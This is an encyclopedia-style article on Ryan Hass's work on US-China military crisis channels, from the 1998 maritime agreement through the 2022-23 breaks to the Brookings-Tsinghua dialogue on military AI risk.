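# Ryan Hass on crisis channels and risk reduction between the United States and China

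## Ryan Hass and the crisis channels between Washington and Beijing

Ryan Hass, an American specialist on China and former diplomat, directs the John L. Thornton China Center at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Much of his writing concerns how the United States can compete with China without starting a war by accident, and crisis channels are central to that work. A crisis channel is an agreed way, such as a hotline, for two governments or militaries to reach each other quickly during an incident. The United States and China have been setting up such channels since 1998, with uneven results. In September 2026 they agreed on one for incidents involving artificial intelligence, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

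Hass grew up in Washington state, graduated from the University of Washington in 2001 and joined the State Department after a year at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. According to his CV, Brookings' *Ryan Hass* (2025), he did consular work in Seoul from 2003 to 2005, then worked in the State Department's Taiwan office until 2007. He studied Mandarin for two years and served in the political section of the embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. From 2013 to 2017 he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He went to Brookings in 2017 and became director of its China center in July 2023. He also advises two consultancies, McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group.

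Hass's White House years matter most here because Washington and Beijing wrote most of their current rules for military encounters then. Hass advised President Obama and senior officials on China policy and coordinated its implementation across government departments. According to his online Brookings biography, *Ryan Hass*, he joined the delegations for Obama's state visit to Beijing in 2014 and Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in 2015. The two defence ministries signed two memoranda just before the 2014 visit and added to them in 2015. As the staff official covering China, Hass was well placed to follow this work, but the biography does not credit him with negotiating any of the texts or with a particular task in preparing Xi's visit. Xi did not make another state visit to Washington until September 2026. Hass, Czin and Chan (2026) assessed where relations were heading after that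 visit in *What's next for US-China relations after Xi Jinping’s state visit?*

### What a crisis channel does

Suppose two military aircraft collide off the Chinese coast. Each government has its own pilots' account and radar tracks, but little idea what the other has concluded. A call lets them compare accounts. It also lets one side explain that the ships it is sending, which might otherwise look like reinforcements, are searching for survivors. And a government that expects an answer within the hour has a reason to wait for it before acting. In a 2008 statement carried by the Washington Examiner, the Pentagon similarly said the purpose of its hotline with China was to "make contact quickly, clarify issues and avoid miscalculations."

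The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to communicate quickly, but it began as a telegraph link so that leaders could also read a message carefully before replying. Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that the two governments later used it dozens of times, and suggest that this experience led American officials to expect Beijing to use crisis channels in the same way.

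The clearest case of a US-China crisis channel working comes from the autumn of 2020. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) recounts that Beijing had read a series of American moves as signs of a possible attack on Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, and that US officials used defence channels to tell their counterparts that no attack was planned or under way. Freeman and McFarland identify the caller as General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer. They add that unofficial talks between experts and former officials, known as Track II, had already carried the Chinese worry to the Pentagon, so Milley knew what he needed to say before he called.

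A crisis channel does not settle the dispute that produced the incident. The United States holds that its forces may gather intelligence anywhere beyond another country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. China holds that foreign militaries need its consent to do so in its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200. American surveillance aircraft fly between those limits, and Chinese fighters intercept them. If the fighters are meant to drive the aircraft away, better communication reduces only the risk of an accident.

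A crisis channel also cannot make either side answer. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the US Navy's radio messages asking for the drone back and then, according to Freeman and McFarland, ignored them. Many Chinese strategists suspect that hotlines embolden the United States in its operations near China's coast, which gives Beijing a reason to leave the hotlines unused. Haenle (2021), who ran China policy on the National Security Council staff before Hass did, also observes in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore* that the officials on the two ends of the line often lack the power to negotiate for their governments.

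It is hard to judge from public evidence how well the channels work overall. International Crisis Group gives them some of the credit for the fact that, as of 2022, the two countries had not had a major incident since 2001. That record is at most suggestive, since luck and skilled flying could also have produced it. Haenle warns of a bias in the other direction, because failures get publicity and successes mostly go unnoticed. His example is from 2009, when he was in the White House. Chinese fishing vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and direct talks with the Chinese military helped resolve the matter.

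### The first agreements and the 2001 collision

The modern channels grew out of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when the Chinese and US militaries had no dependable line of communication. When Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, visited China in December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked him what he had been thinking during the crisis. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," Prueher replied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

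The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement followed within weeks. US Secretary of Defense William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) sets out modest obligations. The two militaries are to hold an annual meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation and an agenda both sides accept. Working groups of specialists can study particular questions, such as how ships should communicate when they meet. Either side can propose a special meeting about a specific concern, but the other has to agree to it. A party that cannot take part must give written notice, and either can leave the agreement on three months' notice.

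The agreement does not cover communication during a crisis. The Congressional Research Service described it as an arrangement to "talk about talking." In April 1998, the foreign ministers announced a separate secure telephone line between the two presidents for emergencies. The first emergency came in May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin declined to take President Clinton's call for several days. The maritime agreement was still well regarded. In 2000, Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official who was otherwise a critic of military exchanges with China, called it a successful confidence-building measure, meaning a modest, often voluntary step that makes each side's conduct easier to interpret.

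On 1 April 2001 a Chinese navy fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, a propeller-driven surveillance aircraft, over the South China Sea. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had been intercepting such flights aggressively since December 2000. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3's crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the PLA detained all 24 of them.

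Prueher, a retired admiral with his own contacts in the Chinese military, was by then the American ambassador in Beijing. He called the foreign ministry and the PLA about the 24 detained Americans, but in the immediate aftermath neither answered or returned his calls. Freeman and McFarland put the wait for the foreign ministry at 12 hours. Jiang then demanded an apology and compensation.

Haenle credits direct intervention by the two countries' leaders, not any working-level channel, with ending the crisis. To resolve it, Prueher delivered a letter to the Chinese foreign minister on 11 April that expressed American regret over the pilot's death and the landing without permission. China released the crew after 11 days, but the United States did not get the aircraft out of China until 3 July.

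The delay in the EP-3 affair came from Chinese officials' lack of readiness to respond, not from the equipment. A presidential line already existed, and the ambassador was in the same city as the people he was calling. The affair is therefore weaker evidence that the two militaries needed a hotline than people often claim. Washington also reduced contact afterwards. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld put military exchanges under case-by-case approval and ruled out ship visits, explaining that "it really wasn't business as usual."

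The maritime talks continued, but the two sides agreed on little. At a session in Honolulu in October 2010, American officers complained of unsafe manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the PLA delegation rejected the possibility of accidents and blamed any danger on the American operations. By that reasoning, another collision would be the United States' fault, and a safety mechanism would have little to fix.

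### From the telephone link to the working group

American defence officials proposed a military hotline in the early 2000s. The PLA accepted the idea in November 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008 to set up a defence telephone link. The Pentagon expected the line to work by the end of March, but a Chinese spokesperson would not commit to a specific day, according to Arms Control Today's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*.

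An Obama-era annex, in the text put online by the University of Southern California (USC), sets out how each side requests a voice or video call on the hotline. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal naming the caller, the person it wants to reach, the reason and a preferred time, normally with 48 hours' notice. The other side should accept or refuse in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the advance notice, and either side can offer a substitute if the official is unavailable. But the deadline for the reply is no shorter, and the whole arrangement is voluntary. A defence minister can therefore refuse a call and still follow the procedure by replying in writing within 24 hours. International Crisis Group suggested exploring shorter notice and response times, though it doubted that building up the hotlines much further would be worth the effort.

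On 19 August 2014, a Chinese fighter intercepted a US Navy P-8 patrol aircraft east of Hainan, brought its wingtip within 20 feet of the plane and then rolled over the top of it, passing within 45 feet. Dutton (2015), in *MOUs*, an article for The National Interest, credits the episode with energising the US government ahead of Obama's trip to Beijing that November. The two countries' defence ministries signed two memoranda of understanding early that month.

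Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), the United States and China each agree voluntarily to brief the other on major policy documents, such as defence white papers, and to invite observers to some of their exercises at least eight weeks ahead. Officers at about the rank of colonel review the notifications each year. Despite its title, the memorandum as signed did not commit either side to announce exercises or missile tests in advance. It left that to annexes that the parties might add later. One annex added later sets out the procedure for crisis calls on the telephone link.

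The other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), covers encounters between ships and aircraft. Its preamble cites rules that both countries had already accepted: the international collision regulations for ships, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation and a 2014 naval code for unplanned encounters at sea. Dutton pointed out that American crews already followed these rules, so any gain would have to come from Chinese conduct. He welcomed the memorandum on those terms but noted that it had no enforcement mechanism. Complaints go to the maritime consultations established in 1998, and neither government has to tell the other whether it disciplined anyone.

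Negotiators ran out of time in 2014 to write rules for encounters between aircraft, the most dangerous kind. They finished the rules in September 2015, and the two sides signed them on the 15th and 18th, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior (Supplement)* (2015). The Lowy Institute reports that pilots are to identify themselves, make their intended manoeuvres known, speak English on the radio and refrain from rude language and gestures. These provisions matter less than a qualification highlighted in The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015): crews should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements." A pilot whose mission is to push a surveillance plane away from the coast could cite that phrase to justify not following them.

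A Joint Staff Dialogue Mechanism, a forum for the two countries' senior military staffs, followed in 2017. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, which surveys these arrangements, lists the mechanism as disbanded.

The same survey dates the last mechanism of the period, the Crisis Communications Working Group, to 2019, whereas Freeman and McFarland give 2020. The group first met in 2020. A Pentagon statement reported by Republic World (2020) refers to the "first" session, which the two militaries held by teleconference on 28 and 29 October. RSIS's *China-US Tension* (2020) also places the first meeting just before the US presidential election, amid rumours of an American strike on islands that China claims. The participants agreed that timely communication in a crisis was important, that regular channels should stay open, and that the two sides should review crises afterwards. These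 were principles, and the Pentagon's statement mentions no obligation to answer the other side's calls.

Less than seven weeks later, the PLA stayed away from that year's maritime consultations, which the two sides had arranged to hold online from 14 to 16 December. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command announced the absence in *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020). The talks later resumed. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that officers from both countries met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 to review recent encounters and assess how the rules of behaviour were working.

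## The case for guardrails over decoupling or confrontation, 2021 to 2024

Three months after the PLA stayed away from the December 2020 consultations, Hass published *Stronger*, a book about how the United States should compete with China. Hass (2021) argued that competition would remain the defining trait of the relationship, but that each country would also gain or lose by how well the two coordinated on problems neither could solve alone, such as pandemics, recessions and nuclear proliferation. He called this mixture competitive interdependence. He told Asia Experts Forum that the phrase was a framing device rather than a cure, and that some disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, have no compromise that would satisfy both sides.

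The China Project's *Ryan Hass on his new book, 'Stronger'* sums up the book's practical advice as running faster instead of trying to trip the other runner. Hass based that advice on an estimate of American strength at the launch event, according to the transcript, Brookings' *Stronger* (2021). He said the US economy was about $7 trillion larger than China's, the US alliance network had no equal, and China had territorial disputes with five countries. He worried that Americans were again treating a rival as ten feet tall, as Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had complained they did with the Soviet Union. The estimate also matters for diplomacy, because a country that expects to keep its lead has less to fear from talking to its rival.

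At the launch, the CNN correspondent Kylie Atwood asked why Washington should work with China at all and not just with allies. Hass cited problems he had seen the two governments handle: Ebola, Iran, North Korea and the American underwater drone that China seized in 2016 and later returned. He added that if a good-faith effort fails, other countries will at least know which side obstructed it. Hotlines did not come up, and the drone is good evidence for persistent diplomacy but not for crisis channels, since Freeman and McFarland report that the two sides seem not to have used the defence telephone link to get it back.

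Hass set out his reasoning more fully in November 2022 in *A Course Correction in America's China Policy*, a policy brief with two Brookings colleagues (Hass, Kim and Bader, 2022). They expect the two governments to manage, but not resolve, the conflict between their ambitions and ideas of government. They argue that neither side can impose its will, because each can devastate the other whoever strikes first and neither would accept a subordinate place. They therefore think the United States should aim to coexist with China on terms that favour American interests, while keeping a lead in innovation. To prevent war, they want understandings on military operations, limits on the military use of new technologies, and arms control.

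Hass (2023) put the point about victory more bluntly in *What America Wants From China*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. He argued that the United States and China are each too strong for the other to invade or to overthrow its government. Trying to bring about China's collapse would also alienate America's partners, almost none of whom want that outcome. He preferred to keep China entangled in the existing international system and to plan beyond Xi, who was then 70 and whose successors might reconsider his course. The essay does not discuss hotlines or military talks, and testimony by Hass on military communication is also hard to find.

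The case for crisis channels needs one more premise, that a war could start by accident. Lasting rivalry and the impossibility of victory make coexistence the reasonable aim, but crisis channels help achieve it only if there is a risk of accident. Hass mostly takes that risk for granted. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, addressed it directly, putting the risk of a military clash at its highest in 50 years (Doshi 2020). In a Brookings podcast interview, *What's the best case scenario for US-China relations?* (2023), Hass named a different danger over Taiwan, that Beijing might conclude its strategy was failing and turn to more aggressive measures. A crisis channel offers little protection against a government that has decided to escalate. It is meant for inadvertent escalation, in which a clash grows through accident, misreading or haste although neither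 side wants it to.

### The breaks of 2022 and 2023

Military contact was limited even before the first break. Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that Beijing seemed reluctant to reopen crisis channels while officials from the two countries were already discussing climate, trade and diplomacy.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises around the island and suspended three sets of military talks. Wuthnow (2022), in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, lists them as the maritime consultations, the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks and a proposed dialogue between theatre commanders, the officers in charge of each side's forces in the region. According to Freeman and McFarland, neither Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin nor General Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart.

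The Biden administration had been asking for "guardrails", meaning rules, habits and channels that keep competition from turning into armed conflict. According to The Diplomat (2022), Beijing replied that guardrails already existed in the three joint communiqués, the statements from 1972 to 1982 best known for their language on Taiwan. So Washington wanted procedures for ships and aircraft, while Beijing was using the same word to ask for American restraint over Taiwan.

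On the day China fired the missiles, Hass spoke at an event held by Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research organisation. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Toward a Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis?*, he interpreted the exercises as nonviolent coercion meant to wear down the confidence of Taiwan's people. He recommended that the United States occasionally show its support for Taiwan openly, but more often say less and do more. Bonny Lin of CSIS pointed to signs that China was being cautious towards the United States. Beijing had announced the exercises two days ahead and held back most of the military activity until Pelosi had left. It had also moved the start from early morning to noon, perhaps to make its forces' actions easier for others to see.

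The crisis passed without a clash between American and Chinese forces, although Beijing had shut the usual channels. This is some evidence against the idea that channels are essential, since each side could follow the other's conduct without them. But both governments had seen the visit coming for some time, whereas a collision between two aircraft would give them no time to prepare.

In a brief published three months later, Hass, Kim and Bader described the efforts to build guardrails as "deadlocked and going nowhere". They attributed the deadlock to the two sides' conflicting goals. The United States wanted rules that would make it safer for the two militaries to operate close together. China wanted American forces farther away, so anything that made their presence safer worked against that goal. They suggested that Washington turn instead to the kinds of risk reduction that American and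 Soviet leaders had managed: arms control, tighter agreements on weapons of mass destruction, and cooperation in space. They also proposed talks on newer dangers that both sides recognised, including autonomous weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The second break, in February 2023, fitted their diagnosis. After the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed into American airspace, Austin tried to call the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, on the defence telephone link. Wei refused the call, and the Chinese defence ministry said that Washington had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Freeman and McFarland add that American officials had understood the link to be meant for such events. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, told senators days later that the PLA was "not answering that call", and Fortune (2023)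 reports that he accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure.

Freeman and McFarland compare the refused call with Milley's successful one in 2020 and suggest that the outcomes differed because of what Beijing feared. In 2023 the balloon was already down, and Beijing had no attack to fear. With only two cases, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that the line may work when China is frightened but not when it is merely angry. The line would still be worth having, since the moments when China is frightened are more dangerous.

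A July 2023 article in Foreign Affairs argued that Beijing understood the value of military contact and was withholding it as leverage. It warned that making concessions in exchange for better communication would reward dangerous behaviour. Instead, it recommended clarifying which military conduct both sides considered unsafe and waiting for Beijing's calculations to change before the summit planned for that autumn. Hass was also cautious about summits, recalling in the podcast interview that Biden and Xi had agreed in Bali in November 2022 to stabilise relations, which then continued to deteriorate.

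The calculations had changed by 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to restore some military communications (Baldor, 2023, *Biden meets with China's President Xi Jinping at APEC meeting*). A week earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) had listed the policy talks and the maritime consultations among the cancelled channels and noted signs that China wanted the summit to succeed. But Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a defence research organisation, told Tandon (2023), in *US sees wins in China summit but tumultuous year looms*, that the two sides often agree to talk and then never meet. China also had no defence minister at the time.

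The theatre commanders did not speak until September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command held a call with General Wu Yanan, who led the PLA's Southern Theater Command. The call came after months of delay, according to China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. The article describes a theatre-level hotline, which either commander could use at short notice, as still an aspiration.

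According to a Chinese commentary in China-US Focus, stronger crisis management reduced risky encounters between ships and aircraft in 2024, and the large exercises China held after the inauguration of Taiwan's president Lai Ching-te that May did not produce a new US-China crisis. This partly supports Hass, but an inauguration in Taipei provokes Beijing less than a visit by the Speaker of the House, and calmer relations could have led to both the talks and the drop in risky encounters.

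### Victory and decoupling

The best-known attack on managing the rivalry came from two Republicans, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, and Mike Gallagher, the congressman who had led the House Select Committee on the CCP. *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), their April essay in Foreign Affairs, which the committee posted online, praised the Biden administration for strengthening alliances and restricting China's access to critical technology. But it complained that the administration was now pursuing a short-term thaw at the expense of a long-term victory. In a passage that Vandenbroeck reprints, Pottinger and Gallagher argued that diplomacy aimed at cooperation was producing only complacency. Meanwhile, they said, China had more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and was supporting Russia, Iran and North Korea. They thought Washington should not play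 for a draw if Beijing was not doing so.

They defined victory, in a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, as China's rulers giving up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends in a hot or cold conflict, and the Chinese people being inspired to explore less repressive models of development. Responsible Statecraft's critical article *House China hawk lights a match on his way out the door* reports that they also wanted to suspend dialogue with Beijing and declare a new cold war. When the columnist Fareed Zakaria called such a strategy a mistake, they replied in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024) that he had considered the risks of confronting China but not the harm from failing to do so.

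Hass agrees with more of this than the slogans suggest. In his 2023 essay he called China aggressive, repressive and selectively revisionist. He wanted long-range missiles and small, dispersed weapons in East Asia, hardened bases, a broad coalition to deter Chinese attacks, and a lasting American lead in technologies that matter for security. The first half of Pottinger and Gallagher's definition also resembles his hope that Beijing will conclude it can do best within existing rules. He disagrees with them about political change in China, which he does not think American pressure can bring about, and about isolating the country. He argued that when China was isolated from the late 1940s into the 1970s, its leaders became embittered and armed America's enemies, and that they could do far more harm now.

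The main disagreement is over how Beijing would respond to greater pressure. Pottinger and Gallagher expect it to back down eventually, as they believe Moscow did. Doshi, by then out of government, told ChinaTalk that they were relying too heavily on the Cold War and that their approach would make conflict much more likely. A reply to their essay, reposted by The CSS Point, added that runaway escalation could force a showdown before the United States had rebuilt its defence industry, as Pottinger and Gallagher wanted it to do. These objections don't prove that pressure would fail, but the Cold War is a poor precedent for suspending dialogue because Washington kept its hotline to Moscow for most of it.

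Advocates of decoupling, the deliberate cutting of economic, technological or scientific ties, worry instead that the ties themselves are dangerous, because a country that relies on its rival's factories cannot compete with it freely. An article in National Review (2021) argued that the West could not win without a "hard decoupling", but admitted that moving supply chains home would be expensive and that companies with large investments in China would resist.

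Hass and his co-authors thought tighter export controls on semiconductors could help, but could damage American competitiveness if Washington made them too broad or imposed them alone. They valued trade with China, worth $718.8 billion in 2021, and considered Chinese students and researchers essential to American technology. In the 2023 interview Hass said the administration's goals made sense even if its methods might be "suboptimal". He also said Chinese contacts had told him they saw "de-risking", the official term for reducing dependence on China, as a polite word for decoupling. Some separation was happening, and his host, the economist David Dollar, noted that US imports from China were down 25 per cent from the year before, against about 5 per cent for imports overall.

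This quarrel probably matters less for crisis channels than the idea of competitive interdependence implies. Trade gives both countries a reason to avoid war, but the argument about accidents would hold without it. Hass's models of risk reduction come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union traded little. An advocate of hard decoupling could consistently want a hotline, and might have more reason to want one, because decoupling would leave fewer business and scientific contacts through which each side could learn what the other was thinking.

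### Silence as a tactic

Some analysts challenge Hass more directly. They share his wish to avoid war but doubt that hotlines will help. Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a threat can work by leaving something to chance. If an American captain cannot be sure that an encounter will stay under control, he may keep his distance. A mechanism that removes this uncertainty may also make him less cautious. Beijing fears this effect on American operations near its coast, while Stokes and Cooper fear that Chinese leaders who feel sure the US military will not escalate may take more risks in harassment short of open conflict.

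They support this by pointing to which agreements Beijing has signed. China accepted mechanisms covering direct conflict with the US military, where its leaders doubted they could control escalation. It resisted extending them to the coast guards or to its maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that also serves the state, and it avoided similar agreements with most of its weaker neighbours. They add that the defence telephone link carried four calls between 2008 and 2014, and that China twice cut it for long periods in protest. Stokes and Cooper wanted to keep existing channels open, but wanted Washington to add new ones only where these would restrain Beijing. They also wanted it to make agreements that include China's neighbours a priority, perhaps even a precondition.

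A week before Pelosi's visit, Morris and Marcrum (2022) went further in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, concluding from a PLA textbook published in 2020 that the Chinese military rations communication in a crisis. It may stall, conceal its intentions and apply military pressure while it waits for a stronger negotiating position. Its senior officers cannot speak to foreign militaries until party leaders have approved what they will say, and another hotline would not speed that up. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior official for Asia, had made the same complaint, saying that the hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms." Morris and Marcrum recommended that Washington use crisis communication to support deterrence and rehearse its own decision-making.

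The China Brief article argues that when Beijing does not answer, Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation, and that when they do answer, they are worried. The calls of 2020 and 2023 fit that reading, but relying on it would be risky. Freeman and McFarland observe that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An American commander whose call went unanswered could not tell whether Chinese leaders were calm or still arguing over what to do.

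Beijing does accept hotlines in some places. Chinese and Indian officers have at least six along their disputed border, where soldiers have fought, and according to China Brief the local commanders can use them without the 48-hour procedure. The same article cites Chinese scholars who favour new lines with the United States, including Hu Bo of Peking University, who proposed one between theatre commanders. Hu also argues, in Freeman and McFarland's account, that China cannot be as open as the United States while it is the weaker military power. If he is right, Beijing may become more open as the gap closes. In 2020, Doshi conceded that Beijing had rarely used the existing mechanisms, but he similarly predicted that a modernised PLA would worry less about revealing weakness.

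Better design could help slightly. Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by the risk analyst Christian Ruhl for a text-only line on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it. The sender would at least know that someone had received the message, and the officer would not have to do anything his superiors had not approved.

Hass came closest to a reply in the 2022 brief, where he and his co-authors conceded most of the point. They accepted that Beijing resists rules for close encounters because it does not want those encounters to be safe, so they advised Washington to look for dangers that both governments want to reduce. They did not address the claim that better channels might embolden China. Their advice also does not change the situation of aircraft crews off the Chinese coast, who still depend on the rules of 2014 and 2015 and on a telephone line that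 Beijing may not answer.

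## Extending the case to military AI, 2019 to 2026

Hass, Kim and Bader proposed talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, but unofficial talks had begun three years earlier. In October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, started a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Hass has taken part for seven years, and most of his ideas about military AI come from these meetings or from people he met with there.

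### Inside the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, explained its origins in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar that Hass moderated. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo had shown how fast AI was improving, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole worried that the United States and China, the two leading developers, would build up military AI without any channel for explaining what they were doing, misread each other, and end up in a conflict neither wanted. He also hoped that rules the two countries worked out would later spread to others, as he thought nuclear norms had.

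The participants are specialists in security and technology, and some are former officials. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, had led the American team for about two years by the time of the webinar. Xiao Qian of CISS said the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the meetings. The two sides meet in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic.

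For the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole thought privacy took the pressure off the conversation. R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher who worked with Hass in the Obama White House and takes part in the dialogue, gave another reason in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast interview with Hass. He said governments can look at the ideas that come out of such talks and still disown them. This also limits what the talks can achieve, because an understanding that either government can disown doesn't bind either of them.

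Some of the dialogue's methods were more inventive than the usual exchange of prepared remarks. Early on, each team wrote memos describing how it thought AI systems fail. Meserole considered these among the dialogue's most useful results. The memos made it harder for planners in either country to justify rushing their own systems into service on the grounds that the other side did not understand the technology's faults.

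Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the dialogue's war games, wrote scenarios in which an AI-related accident could have been either country's fault. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Schneider said the games also exposed disagreements, and that each side's choice of scenarios showed which dangers it took most seriously.

Kahl and Hass reported the results in April 2024 in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the law of war, particularly the principles of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. They also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control" and that humans must control and answer for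 the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The word "appropriate" could cover an officer who approves every shot, or one who switches on a system that then picks its own targets. The teams had noticed this kind of problem early and started a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including autonomy, lethality and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions that the two governments' agencies had published instead of trying to write common ones. Dong Ting of CISS said the point was to find out why the definitions differed.

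The teams therefore published separate glossaries. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts divide weapons into offensive and defensive ones. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts instead distinguish lethal from non-lethal weapons. A ban on "offensive" AI weapons would thus rely on a category that only the Chinese glossary contains. The Americans drew on government documents where they could, but stated that none of their definitions was official.

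The work later moved from weapons to crises. In February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In the American list, unintentional escalation means that a state crosses a line another state considers significant, without intending or expecting to. The list also describes an AI-powered military crisis that is out of control. In one version, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly. In another, governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side is escalating deliberately.

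Comparing definitions can reveal disagreements but does not resolve them. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, another participant, was still calling for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He worried that each country could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

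### Two agendas for official talks

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI at their November 2023 summit. The White House's account of the agreement mentioned the risks of advanced AI, while China's Xinhua news agency reported only that there would be a dialogue. Hass and Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, took this difference as a warning in their Brookings paper *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They pointed out that "AI" in such meetings could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse, and feared that talks without a narrower subject would become a "ritual airing of grievances".

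Webster and Hass considered it impossible for either country to give up military AI, which both armed forces already used in autopilots, target recognition and intelligence analysis. They instead wanted the two governments to develop common expectations about how rigorously to test AI-enabled systems before deploying them. For an early success, they suggested an understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. They also thought the two countries could work on sharing climate and disease data securely and on compatible ways of labelling AI-generated media.

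Webster and Hass also advised leaving out two subjects that they thought would lead nowhere. China would want to complain about American export controls on advanced chips, and the United States about China's use of machine learning for domestic surveillance. Leaving out both was probably a bigger concession for Beijing than for Washington, because chip controls were holding back China's AI industry, whereas Chinese surveillance at home did little direct harm to the United States. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably have wondered why the talks should cover the dangers of AI but exclude the policy that most hindered China's efforts to build it.

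In their April article, written weeks before the first official meeting, Hass and Kahl proposed a longer list of subjects. They wanted the governments to discuss how human judgment could prevent unintended military escalation. They also included threats to which both countries are vulnerable: AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, power grids and air traffic control, and the use of AI to help make dangerous pathogens. These threats broadened the case for talking because criminals or terrorists could cause such harm without either government's involvement.

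They also asked which channels the governments should use to clarify their intentions when a deepfake, a realistic video or recording made with AI, starts in one country and circulates in the other. This extends Hass's older argument about crisis channels to AI, though a call would settle less here than after a collision at sea. A government accused of making a video can deny it whether or not it is guilty, and if a private citizen made it, officials may not know where it came from. A call would be more useful to a government that finds a deepfake of its own leader and wants to disown it before the other side reacts.

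A deepfake could also make the channel itself unreliable. To address this, Kahl proposed that both sides promise not to imitate each other's official communications and agree on ways to verify voices and messages. His proposal appeared in Sisson's collection *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, to which four members of the dialogue contributed.

### How AI could worsen an accident

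Edelman gave the most concrete account of the danger in June 2026 on Hass's podcast, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* He imagined a downed plane, or an anti-aircraft system with "some AI layered in" that goes wrong, and nobody able to describe what happened. Each country already suspects the other of fielding the technology before it is ready. Edelman said this kind of accident is familiar, but governments would have less time to talk and decide what to do.

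Edelman also warned of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. His counterexample was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. Hass, who was interviewing him, ended the conversation by saying he hoped the spirit of Petrov would guide both countries.

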